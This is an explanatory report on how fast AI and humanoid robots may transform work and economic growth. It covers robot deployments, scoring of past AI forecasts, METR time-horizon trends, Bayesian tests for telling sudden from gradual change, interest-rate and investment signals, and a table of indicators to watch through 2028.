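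Playground, which sells robot evaluations, also found much faster progress since September. By its measure, the leading system's odds of beating an older reference model used to double every five months and now double every five weeks. If that pace continued for a year, the top system would complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks, each in about three minutes and for $12. At the pace of the previous two years, it would complete about a quarter of them.

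The faster trend may not last, because it covers less than three months and much of the rise came from two models released within eight days of each other. Robots would still be expensive under the optimistic projection. A worker who costs an employer $40 an hour costs $2 for three minutes, and would probably do the task faster. A 90% success rate would also be far too low for most production lines. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested the model on 12 benchmarks and similarly concluded that it is largely competent at controlling robots but not yet practical.

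### Robots already at work

Factories have used robots for decades. They installed about 542,000 in 2024 and had about 4.7 million in operation, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most repeat a fixed movement, such as welding the same seam, with parts arriving in the same position each time. Humanoid robots are meant to handle more varied work in buildings designed for people.

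Few humanoid robots were doing paid production work by the end of 2025. One of the first commercial contracts began in 2024 at a warehouse near Atlanta run by the logistics company GXO, where Agility Robotics' Digit robots move plastic boxes. They had moved more than 100,000 by November 2025, or about 200 a day. The contract shows that a customer will pay for humanoids, but not that they can replace many workers, since one person could probably move 200 boxes in an hour or two.

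BMW's test of a humanoid robot from the company Figure was closer to a pilot, although it ran on a working production line in South Carolina. Over about 11 months, the robot loaded more than 90,000 metal parts for welding. According to Figure, the job required the robot to complete each cycle in 84 seconds and place more than 99% of parts correctly. A robot can therefore meet a factory's requirements for one narrow, repeated task. In January 2026, Elon Musk said that Tesla's humanoids were not yet doing a material amount of work in its factories.

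Sales figures can overstate how many humanoid robots do industrial work. The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 humanoids in 2025, but many went to laboratories, universities and entertainment venues.

### Why factories change slowly

Factories can't replace machines as quickly as they can download software. American statisticians assume that most industrial machinery lasts about 16 years. If firms replaced it at a steady rate, they would replace about 6% a year and less than a third in five years. They could scrap old machines early if the savings were large enough, but each new machine has to work with the rest of the line, and installing it usually means stopping production.

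Using AI well also takes time. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang, Kroff and Brynjolfsson (2025) studied tens of thousands of American manufacturers using Census Bureau data from 2017 and 2021. Factories that adopted AI became less productive and less profitable in the short run. They held more unfinished goods, bought more robots and reduced their workforces. Productivity fell by about 1.3 percentage points in a simple comparison, and by around 60 points after correcting for which firms chose to adopt AI. The second estimate is so large that it is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

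The losses were concentrated in older businesses. Roughly a third of the loss at older factories came from abandoning established practices for managing production, such as tracking performance indicators. Factories that had adopted AI before 2017 grew faster over time, as the productivity J-curve predicts. But that result covers only factories that survived, so it may overstate the later gains. The study also predates modern language models, which may be easier to introduce.

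### What could shorten the delay

Better software could improve robots that factories already own. The early Astra demonstrations used inexpensive arms. If the same skills worked on the millions of industrial robots in operation, firms could benefit without waiting for their current machinery to wear out. Most of those robots would still need cameras, different grippers and new safety arrangements.

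AI can also speed up the development of new robots. GPT-6 Astra can produce 3D models of mechanical parts, including a car transmission, so it could help engineers try more designs. Williams expects roboticists to use it to create simulated environments and training data, which would ease the shortage of demonstrations. A simulated robot can practise thousands of times without breaking anything. Skills learned in simulation carry over less well to real robots when the task depends on friction or soft materials, because these are hard to simulate accurately.

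Investment and production capacity are growing too. Chinese robotics companies raised $3.4 billion in venture capital in 2025, 42% more than American ones, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build*. Chinese factories installed just over half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so Chinese robot makers have a large home market and suppliers nearby.

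The United States has about 54 million mainly manual jobs. If humanoid robot production doubled every year from 13,000 in 2025, manufacturers would not have built one robot for every ten of those jobs until around 2033, or 2031 if production tripled every year, even if every robot went to the United States. One robot could do more than one person's work by running day and night, but only if it worked about as fast as a person.

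Production of humanoid robots could physically grow much faster. The world makes about 90 million motor vehicles a year, and a humanoid contains far less material than a car. But companies would convert car factories on that scale only if the robots were reliable enough to sell, so reliability is the more immediate limit.

### How much work is physical?

In the US Labor Department's 2024 survey of occupations, about 35% of jobs were in seven mainly manual groups: production, construction, repair, transport and warehousing, food service, cleaning and farming. Adding care assistants, police officers, guards and personal services such as hairdressing brings the total to about 44%. Because many of these jobs pay poorly, they account for about 25% to 30% of all wages. Manufacturing provides about 8% of jobs and 10% of GDP.

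The remaining 56% of jobs include nursing, teaching and shop work, which require people to be physically present for much of the day. Health professionals, teaching staff and sales workers hold about a fifth of all jobs. If half of their work is physical, purely cognitive work makes up about 46% of employment. This is broadly consistent with Jones and Tonetti's assumption that cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP, because workers receive only about three-fifths of national income.

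AI could therefore suddenly transform employment without any progress in robotics. If employers cut a fifth of cognitive work within five years, about 9% of American workers would lose their jobs. If none of them found other work, unemployment would rise from 4% to about 13%, which is within Amodei's range. But some would move into physical jobs, which would reduce unemployment but could hold down wages in those jobs and make robots less attractive to buy.

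In the weak-links calculation, even unlimited cognitive work would raise US output by only about half at an elasticity of 0.5, so growth could not keep accelerating for long without machines that do physical work. Cognitive automation would also reach a smaller share of jobs in poorer countries, where farm work is more common. Agriculture employs about a quarter of the world's workers, but fewer than 2% of those in the United States.

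## How past forecasts have turned out

Claims about the next few years depend partly on the judgement of the people who make them, and enough of their past forecasts can now be checked to test that judgement. In large surveys, experts and skilled forecasters have often underestimated AI progress, while some AI developers have set dates for advances that proved too early. Few forecasts about jobs or economic growth can be checked yet.

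### Scoring a forecast fairly

Scoring a forecast fairly requires the forecaster's exact words, the date they gave and a rule for deciding whether the forecast came true. Forecasts about what AI can do should also be scored separately from forecasts about how much people use it or how it affects the economy.

In his best-known forecast about code, on 10 March 2025, Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and said that in twelve months we "may be in a world" where it writes "essentially all of the code". A photo caption in Fore's *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (2025) dropped the "may", which made the forecast sound more certain than it was. The article also said the prediction could mean the loss of thousands of jobs, but Amodei's forecast was about code, and he added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted.

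He didn't say how to judge whether the forecast came true. "The code" could mean all the world's code or just Anthropic's, and it could include scripts that someone runs once and throws away. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* judged the forecast by lines of code merged at Anthropic, a generous but checkable reading.

A score should also reflect how confident the forecaster was. Redwood reads Amodei's words as roughly a 65% chance of success within six months, which leaves 35% for a miss. A forecaster who had given a miss an 80% chance would have put 2.3 times as much probability on the actual outcome, an advantage of about 1.2 bits (log₂ 2.3). If Amodei had been 99% sure of success, that advantage would have been more than six bits.

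### Amodei's forecasts about code

Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code had not come true at Anthropic by its deadline. Seven months after the forecast, Redwood Research estimated that AI was writing about half of the company's merged code, and 90% only on a minority of teams. Amodei told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then limited the claim to "many teams". In its 2026 studies, Anthropic put the share at over 80%, so he was right about the direction but at least several months too early.

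ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* found that the forecast had not come true across the industry after six months. By March 2026, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) said that AI might well be writing 90% of new lines, which is plausible. The industry-wide forecast missed its first date, but its result for the second is unclear because nobody counts the world's code.

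In January 2026, Amodei forecast that a model might do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to 12 months, which means by January 2027 at the latest. Webmatrices' *The Rolling Six Months* (2026) treats this as his earlier forecast about writing code with a later deadline, but the new forecast is much more ambitious because writing code is only part of an engineer's work. It will probably prove wrong, since OpenAI's agents still need help to finish many research tasks that take a few hours. But Amodei said only that it "might" happen, so a miss would be weak evidence of poor judgement.

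Anthropic has made a firmer forecast for about the same time. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* is sceptical of the forecast and notes that no other AI company seems to have an official date of this kind.

### Is reality keeping up with *AI 2027*?

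*AI 2027* described one possible future in detail, but not all of its authors expected events to move that fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of them, explains that 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely year for an intelligence explosion, though his median had already moved to 2028. The other authors had later medians. The post suggests reading the scenario as faster than about 80% of the futures they considered possible.

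*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own forecasts, estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real programs, but the best score was 74.5%. The leading company reached a $500 billion valuation in October 2025 instead of June. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

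*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to 70–90%. Some of the rise may come from the scoring, because its authors had dropped old predictions from the list, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. They judged that the scenario had been right about coding automation in early 2026 but wrong about China. In the scenario, China's government merges the country's AI projects in the middle of the year, which has not happened.

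By November, reality seemed to be ahead of the scenario in one respect. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's assessment of Anthropic to estimate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months earlier than in the scenario. This estimate relies on METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

AI progress is well behind the *AI 2027* scenario when measured by time horizons, though it is ahead on another measure. A forecasting model behind the scenario implied that by the end of 2026 AI would complete tasks of about three working weeks with 80% reliability. Naam's comparison put the 80% horizon on METR's tasks at about 11 hours for OpenAI's models. The gap is between three and four doublings, or about a year at the current pace.

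### How the authors' dates have moved

The authors have also changed their own forecasts several times. They use two milestones. An "automated coder" is good enough that an AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" is good enough that the company would choose AI alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the figures for early 2026.

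| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Kokotajlo moved his forecast dates later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026. Revising a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, but such large swings suggest that any one date deserves little confidence. The November dates apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI down.

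Others also changed their forecast dates after METR's assessment. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that people are updating too quickly, because METR's findings concern the automation of AI research and do not show that the resulting systems would match the best experts in other fields, where data may be harder to collect. This is a strong objection to the authors' estimate of a 35–65% chance that AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive work by the end of 2027, but a weaker one to their forecast for AI research itself.

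### Forecasts of METR's time horizons

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would stay below about 40 hours. At the time, the leading model had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year.

Within weeks of Cotra's median forecast of a 24-hour horizon, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a plausible range of five to 66 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that 24 hours was much too low and guessed that the figure would exceed 100. In November, Kinniment and colleagues found that leading models could finish tasks of about 40 hours, or one work week. That is above the original median but close to the top of the original range, and the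 revised guess of more than 100 hours now looks too high. The comparison is only approximate because METR changed its tasks in between.

Extrapolating the most recent trend would have been more accurate than either forecast. *METR Time Horizons* calculated in early 2026 that horizons were growing tenfold a year, although it also predicted a slowdown. Tenfold growth would have raised a five-hour horizon to about 50 hours in a year.

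Greenblatt made a similar mistake in 2025, when he expected slower progress than followed. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he cut his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, because AI had improved less dramatically that year than he had thought possible. He expected horizons to double about every 170 days. Starting from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, that rate would have given about 15 hours by November 2026, less than half of what METR found. He has since raised his probability above 25%. It is too early to score any of these probabilities.

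### How sceptical forecasters did

The same rules apply to forecasts of slower progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across that question and three other AI tests, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts.

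These are serious misses, but the four results are not independent, because the same improvements in language models drove all of them. The participants expected far more progress than occurred in cheap green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Across all the questions with known answers, a simple rule that extended current trends was more accurate than the individual forecasters.

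The institute's current expert panel has also been too cautious about AI. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, its experts' median forecast for the longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year was 3.4 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR published a figure of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. The experts expected AI to reach eight hours by 2030, and superforecasters expected it by 2028. If Naam's figure of 11 hours is right, AI has already passed eight hours.

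Sceptics have been right too. Redwood Research correctly doubted Amodei's forecast about code. But the sceptics' most important forecasts cannot be judged yet. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that 2027 would look much like 2025, and Acemoglu's estimate of a productivity gain below 1% covers a decade.

### What experts expect for growth and jobs

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public from October 2025 to February 2026. The economists gave a 47% chance to moderate AI progress by 2030 and a 14% chance to rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people.

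Despite expecting better AI, the median respondent in every group, including employees of AI companies, forecast growth of only 2.5% a year. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the working paper behind the survey, compares this with a typical medium-term forecast of 2.0% from government agencies and private forecasters. The 17.1% figure for Anthropic's employees is far higher partly because a model calculated it from their views of AI, while respondents to this survey forecast growth directly.

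Economists also said what they would expect if progress turned out to be rapid:

| US measure | Economists' median in the rapid scenario |
|---|---|
| GDP growth | 3.5% a year |
| Adults working or looking for work, 2030 | 59.1%, down from 62.6% in 2025 |
| Adults working or looking for work, 2050 | 55%, with about half of the fall due to AI |
| Unemployment | 6% |

The forecasters were very uncertain. Their 80% range was 1% to 7% a year for growth in 2050, and 45.5% to 61% for the share of adults in the labour force. But even the top of their growth range is below the 9.4% average in Anthropic's extreme scenario, and their unemployment figure is well below Amodei's 10–20%.

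Part of the moderate scenario has already happened. It included AI that can complete five-day coding tasks, which the leading models in METR's tests now do about half the time. Other parts, such as robots that can find their way around homes and do basic tasks, are harder to compare with today's tests.

The institute's panel was more open to very large effects over a longer period. In the spring of 2026, its experts gave AI a 35% chance of mattering about as much as electricity by 2040, and another 35% chance of mattering more. Most expected that AI would eventually outperform skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work. They gave a median date of 2050 if it does, and a one-in-four chance by 2039. The panel was forecasting when most of its members will agree that such AI exists, so the answers partly reflect what people expect other experts to think. The panel answered before the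 new models of autumn 2026 and METR's assessment of Anthropic.

### Too low on capability, too high on economic effects?

Patel once said that models become "more impressive" as fast as AI optimists predict, but "more useful" only as fast as sceptics predict. Famous cases seem to fit this pattern, but they are a poor sample because people remember forecasts that failed spectacularly. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad years before most experts expected, while Hinton's warning about radiologists did not come true within the ten years he gave.

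A fairer test uses questions that somebody chose before the answers were known. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports how 421 people did on such a set for the end of 2025:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real programs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 62% | 82% |
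| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasts largely don't follow the pattern. The test score forecasts were too low twice, too high once and nearly exact twice. The revenue forecast was much too low, only partly because it started from an outdated figure.

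These forecasters were far from typical, as half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. That probably explains why they predicted AI test scores more accurately than the general experts of 2022, though the shorter forecasting period must also have helped. Within the group, those who expected such machines before 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

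Broad panels have often underestimated how capable AI would become, but people who follow AI closely have not done so consistently. The claim that economic forecasts have been too high has much less support. Revenue measures what customers pay, not what happens to jobs or growth, and the main forecasts of those outcomes cover periods that won't end for years. For example, the latest date in Amodei's forecast for the loss of entry-level jobs is May 2030.

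This record is a reason to take seriously the test-score extrapolations of people who expect a sudden transformation, but it offers little support for their predictions about employment. Faster progress on tests is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because they expect the delays to come later. The revenue figures fit their view less well, since customers were buying AI about twice as fast as even enthusiasts had predicted. Still, $30.4 billion is only about a thousandth of US output, so sales could grow very quickly for some time before they noticeably affected national growth.

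The economists' growth forecasts depend little on how capable AI becomes. They forecast annual growth only one percentage point higher in the rapid scenario than in their general forecast. If they have underestimated AI's abilities, their growth forecasts could still be nearly right, provided they are correct about how slowly better AI increases output. No forecast that has come due so far tests that assumption.

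## Which observations would tell the views apart

An observation helps decide between two views only if it is more likely under one than the other. If both camps expect the next model to break a coding record, a new record doesn't favor either view.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose someone gives sudden change a 20% chance and gradual change 80%. They then learn that AI has saturated a well-known benchmark, meaning that it matches experts on every task. They think this was 95% likely if change will be sudden and 80% likely if it will be gradual. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives a new chance of sudden change of

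(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.80) ≈ 23%

Suppose they learn instead that software payrolls have fallen by a quarter in one year while software output has risen. They give this a 50% chance if change will be sudden and 2% if it will be gradual. The new chance is

(0.20 × 0.50) / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.02) ≈ 86%

The second result depends heavily on the 2%. Someone who thinks outsourcing could easily produce the same figures might use 10% instead, which gives 56%. A year without such a fall lowers the chance of sudden change from 20% to about 11%.

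Counting ten saturated benchmarks as ten separate pieces of evidence would be a mistake, because the same improvements in the same models probably explain all ten. Doing so would raise the 20% to 58%.

### What the two camps both expect

In late 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project. It grew out of a two-day workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

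The statement depends on "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that learns, adapts, works alone and coordinates at least as well as the best people, and does virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. Both camps expect AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They think people whose tasks AI takes over will probably be able to switch to other tasks, and firms will adopt AI fairly gradually. They also expect that automating part of AI research will speed up the whole, but not dramatically, because something else will become the bottleneck.

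Both camps also think AI could saturate most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They expect early 2029 to look basically like 2025, with people still employed to do most things. None of these observations would therefore help much in telling the views apart.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the decade. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

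The *AI 2027* side gave no equally clear condition, but thought strong AGI would more likely than not arrive within ten years. Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, Thomas Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. If 2035 passed without strong AGI, that would count heavily against them, but this evidence would take years to arrive.

Part of the agreement may already be out of date. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before is hard to reconcile with a speed-up that is "not dramatic". Kokotajlo and Lifland have since moved their forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027, so they may no longer expect 2029 to be ordinary.

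*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) suggests earlier triggers for reconsidering slow forecasts, including AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Both triggers need stricter definitions. AI is close to the first on METR's self-contained tasks, but much further away if the work must satisfy an employer. For the second, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks of a certain size unaided, which is not the same as automating 46% of research.

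### Nordhaus's tests for accelerating growth

Economists have looked for signs of an approaching transformation in national statistics. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, uses "singularity" for a boundary beyond which economic growth accelerates sharply because of advances in computing and AI. William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate, proposed six signs:

1. Capital can easily replace labour.
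2. Productivity growth is rising.
3. Capital's share of income is rising.
4. Capital is growing relative to output, perhaps at an increasing rate.
5. Information technology makes up a growing share of capital.
6. More productivity growth is missing from the official accounts.

The third sign follows from the first. In the standard formula, the ratio of capital's income to workers' income is proportional to

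(effective capital per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Suppose capital receives 40% of income and effective capital per worker doubles. If σ is 1.25, capital's share rises to 43%. If σ is 0.8, it falls to 36%, because workers have become the scarce input. A rising share is therefore a hint that machines can replace people easily, although higher monopoly profits can also raise it.

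Nordhaus concluded in 2015, and again in 2021, that the singularity was not near. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates his analysis and keeps the second, third and fifth of his signs. It drops the first and sixth because they are hard to measure, and the fourth because capital might grow faster than output early in a transformation and more slowly later. It also adds its own indicators, for a total of 12.

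On 1 July 2026 the lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". It rated six indicators neutral, including growth in output and in labour productivity. Four gave mild evidence, including real interest rates and electricity generation. The two that gave strong evidence were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in businesses' fixed assets.

The two strong ratings are less striking than they seem, because the lab compares each indicator with a range centred on its 2010 level. A trend that began long before ChatGPT can therefore receive a high rating just by continuing. The lab describes both indicators as continuing their historical rise, which a proponent of gradual change would also have expected.

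Productivity is harder to interpret than its neutral rating implies. GSFM's *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026) reports a rise of 2.9% over the year to the first quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 1.5% for 2007–2019 in MUFG's *Productivity Ebbs and Flows with Technology Cycles* (2026). In February, Brynjolfsson argued that a productivity revival had begun (Fortune, 2026). The same article cites an economist who noted that output had risen while employment fell in information and communication industries, where an effect of AI should appear first.

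GSFM, a fund manager, suspects that much of the national rise in productivity comes from building data centres, which adds to output but needs little labour. Company executives credit AI with raising their firms' productivity by an average of 1.8% in 2025 and expect a 3.0% gain in 2026, according to the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*. Developers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged their own speed, which is a reason to treat such estimates cautiously.

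Better data may not settle the question quickly. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* notes that economists recognised the 1990s productivity surge only when it was well under way.

### What interest rates can reveal

Financial markets might give an earlier signal, because investors act on what they expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that a belief in imminent transformation should raise real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now. People who expect AI to kill everyone have little reason either. In both cases borrowers must offer more to attract savings. In a simple model,

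real rate ≈ impatience + yearly risk of extinction + θ × expected growth in consumption

where θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With impatience at 1%, no extinction risk and θ at 1, growth of 2% a year implies a real rate of 3%. Growth of 30% a year, which Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI, implies 31%.

A small chance of such growth has a much smaller effect. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that growth averages 30% over the next decade and a 90% chance that it stays at 2%. The ten-year real rate is then only about 4%, because there is still a 90% chance that the bond's payout will be worth as much to its owner as before. If the chance of 30% growth were 50%, the rate would be about 9%. The test can therefore detect a widespread conviction that explosive growth is coming, but would easily miss a belief that it is possible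 but unlikely.

Share prices are a poorer guide. Growth raises future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today, and the prospect of extinction lowers share prices.

When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first proposed the test, long-term real rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it. Rates have since risen a lot. The US ten-year real rate was 2.91% on 2 December 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) found that most of the rise in ten-year rates between February and September was in the real rate, not in expected inflation.

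The rise in yields is in the direction the test predicts, but there are more ordinary explanations. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, links the rise to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments. Companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had sold nearly $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025, according to a Chinese-language report, 金融界's *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率，全球经济与股市繁荣面临“资本稀缺”考验* (2026). The US budget deficit is far larger, at about $1.9 trillion.

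Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames the deficit for high interest rates. He argues that if AI companies' borrowing were the cause, rates should have fallen in early November, when investors sold AI shares over fears of tighter rules on data centres. They barely moved. However, *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (MarketWatch, 2026) reports that rates fell sharply during an AI sell-off in October, before fears of Federal Reserve rate rises pushed them up again. The October fall isn't decisive either, because frightened investors often move from shares to government bonds, which lowers rates whatever they think about AI.

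A more systematic study, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), examined US bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Contrary to what Chow and colleagues would predict, long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus predicted an earlier date for general AI.

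Investors therefore seem to take AI news seriously, but it is unclear what they conclude from it. In the simplest model, they became slightly more pessimistic about growth or slightly less worried about an extreme outcome such as extinction. They may instead expect the gains to go mainly to shareholders. Households that lose out would then want more safe savings, which would push rates down. In a model by Caleb Maresca, described in an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero.

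A real interest rate near 3% is reasonable evidence that most bond investors are not confident of explosive growth within ten years. It is weak evidence about whether they give such growth a one-in-ten chance, and even weaker evidence about a milder transformation in which many office workers lose their jobs.

### What spending and revenue show

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so it does not measure what they will spend on AI in the next few years.

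Annual figures are more useful. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the same five companies' capital spending rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, with about $755 billion forecast for 2026. That forecast equals 2.4% of US output, compared with a peak of about 1.5% for the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s.

In Wachter and Wachter's model, productivity in the AI sector must rise about 2.7-fold for this spending to break even. That rise would add five percentage points to total US growth by 2030, and further booms of the same size could bring the total added to 58 points. Safe interest rates rise by only about half a percentage point in the model, even though expected long-run growth is about 7% a year. The boom is so uncertain that investors still want safe bonds, which is another reason why calm bond markets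 are weak evidence against a transformation.

The calculation shows what companies need to happen but doesn't predict whether it will. Sarma and colleagues give several reasons for caution. The biggest spenders also make some of the boldest forecasts, so their spending is not independent evidence for those forecasts. A company may also invest without expecting a transformation, because it would be ruined if a rival achieved one first. And these companies have few other ways to invest so much money.

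Heavy investment is also compatible with gradual change. Electrification required heavy investment, and its productivity gains came decades later. Spending on AI does make a sudden transformation more feasible, since AI cannot take over much work without chips to run on.

Revenue is better evidence than investment because customers are paying for something they already have. But revenue figures don't show whether a tool helps an accountant or replaces her. Extrapolating revenue growth doesn't help either, because any company whose sales kept tripling would eventually outgrow the world economy.

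AI companies' revenue would help tell the views apart. As a rough calculation, if cognitive work is worth a third of US output, or about $10 trillion a year, and AI replaced a fifth of it at a quarter of the cost, AI companies would earn about $500 billion a year from that work alone. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026 and had barely changed in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*. The company says it is growing rapidly. If revenue stayed near today's level until 2029, that would be hard to reconcile with sudden change, unless competition had made AI extremely cheap. However, revenue of $500 billion would not prove that AI had replaced anyone.

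### Eight indicators to watch

The table lists what someone holding each view might expect to see by the end of 2028. "Gradual" covers both slow diffusion and the economists' argument about bottleneck tasks. No forecaster has committed to these thresholds.

| Indicator | Latest reading | If sudden, by end of 2028 | If gradual, by end of 2028 | Likely delay | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
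| Finished software per engineer | Up 13.7% after firms adopt agents (Chen and Stratton) | Up a further 80% | Up a further 20% | 6–12 months | Teams split work into smaller pieces |
| Freelance projects AI completes unaided | 16.1% (Remote Labor Index) | Over 80% | 30–80% | 1–3 months | Developers train models on similar projects |
| Pace of AI progress at a leading company | About twice the earlier pace (METR) | Four times or more | Under three times | 3–6 months | Outsiders can't check the company's data |
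| Junior hiring: employment gap for young workers in exposed jobs | 19% (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | Over 40% | About 30% or less | About a year | People who switch occupations count twice |
| Number of coders | Growing about 1% a year (Crane and Soto) | Down a quarter within one year | Changing by under 5% a year | 1–2 years | Recession or outsourcing |
| Labour productivity growth | 2.9% over a year (GSFM) | Over 4% a year in 2027–28 | 1.5–3% a year | 2–5 years | Data-centre construction or the J-curve |
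| Certified uses without a person in control, such as driverless cars | About one US road mile in 15,000 (Waymo) | One in 500 | One in 2,500 | Several years | Approvals rise, but only for AI that assists people |
| Ten-year real interest rate | 2.91% (EconoTimes) | Over 5% | 1–3.5% | None, if investors foresee the change | Deficits, or gains that go mainly to shareholders |

Some of the thresholds extend existing figures, and the rest are rough judgements. The software row assumes that the fast and slow growth rates in Chen and Stratton's simulations continue for two years. In the junior hiring row, the gap either keeps widening at its recent pace or widens as fast as the slow end of Amodei's forecast implies. Driverless mileage quadruples every year in the sudden case and doubles every year in the gradual one.

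The rows differ in which view they can rule out. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to do very well on tests, so a score of 85% on freelance projects would be little evidence against their view, while a score stuck at 25% would be strong evidence against sudden change. A fall of a quarter in payrolls in one year, by contrast, would be very hard to explain as gradual change, but stable employment in 2028 would still leave time for a late and rapid fall.

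The order in which the indicators move also matters. People who expect a sudden transformation predict that faster AI research will improve the work AI can do unaided, which will then weaken hiring and raise output. If research stayed very fast for two years but AI still failed most freelance projects, the most likely explanation would be that progress was confined to work a program can check. If AI completed the projects but few firms gave it such work, slow diffusion would be the better explanation.

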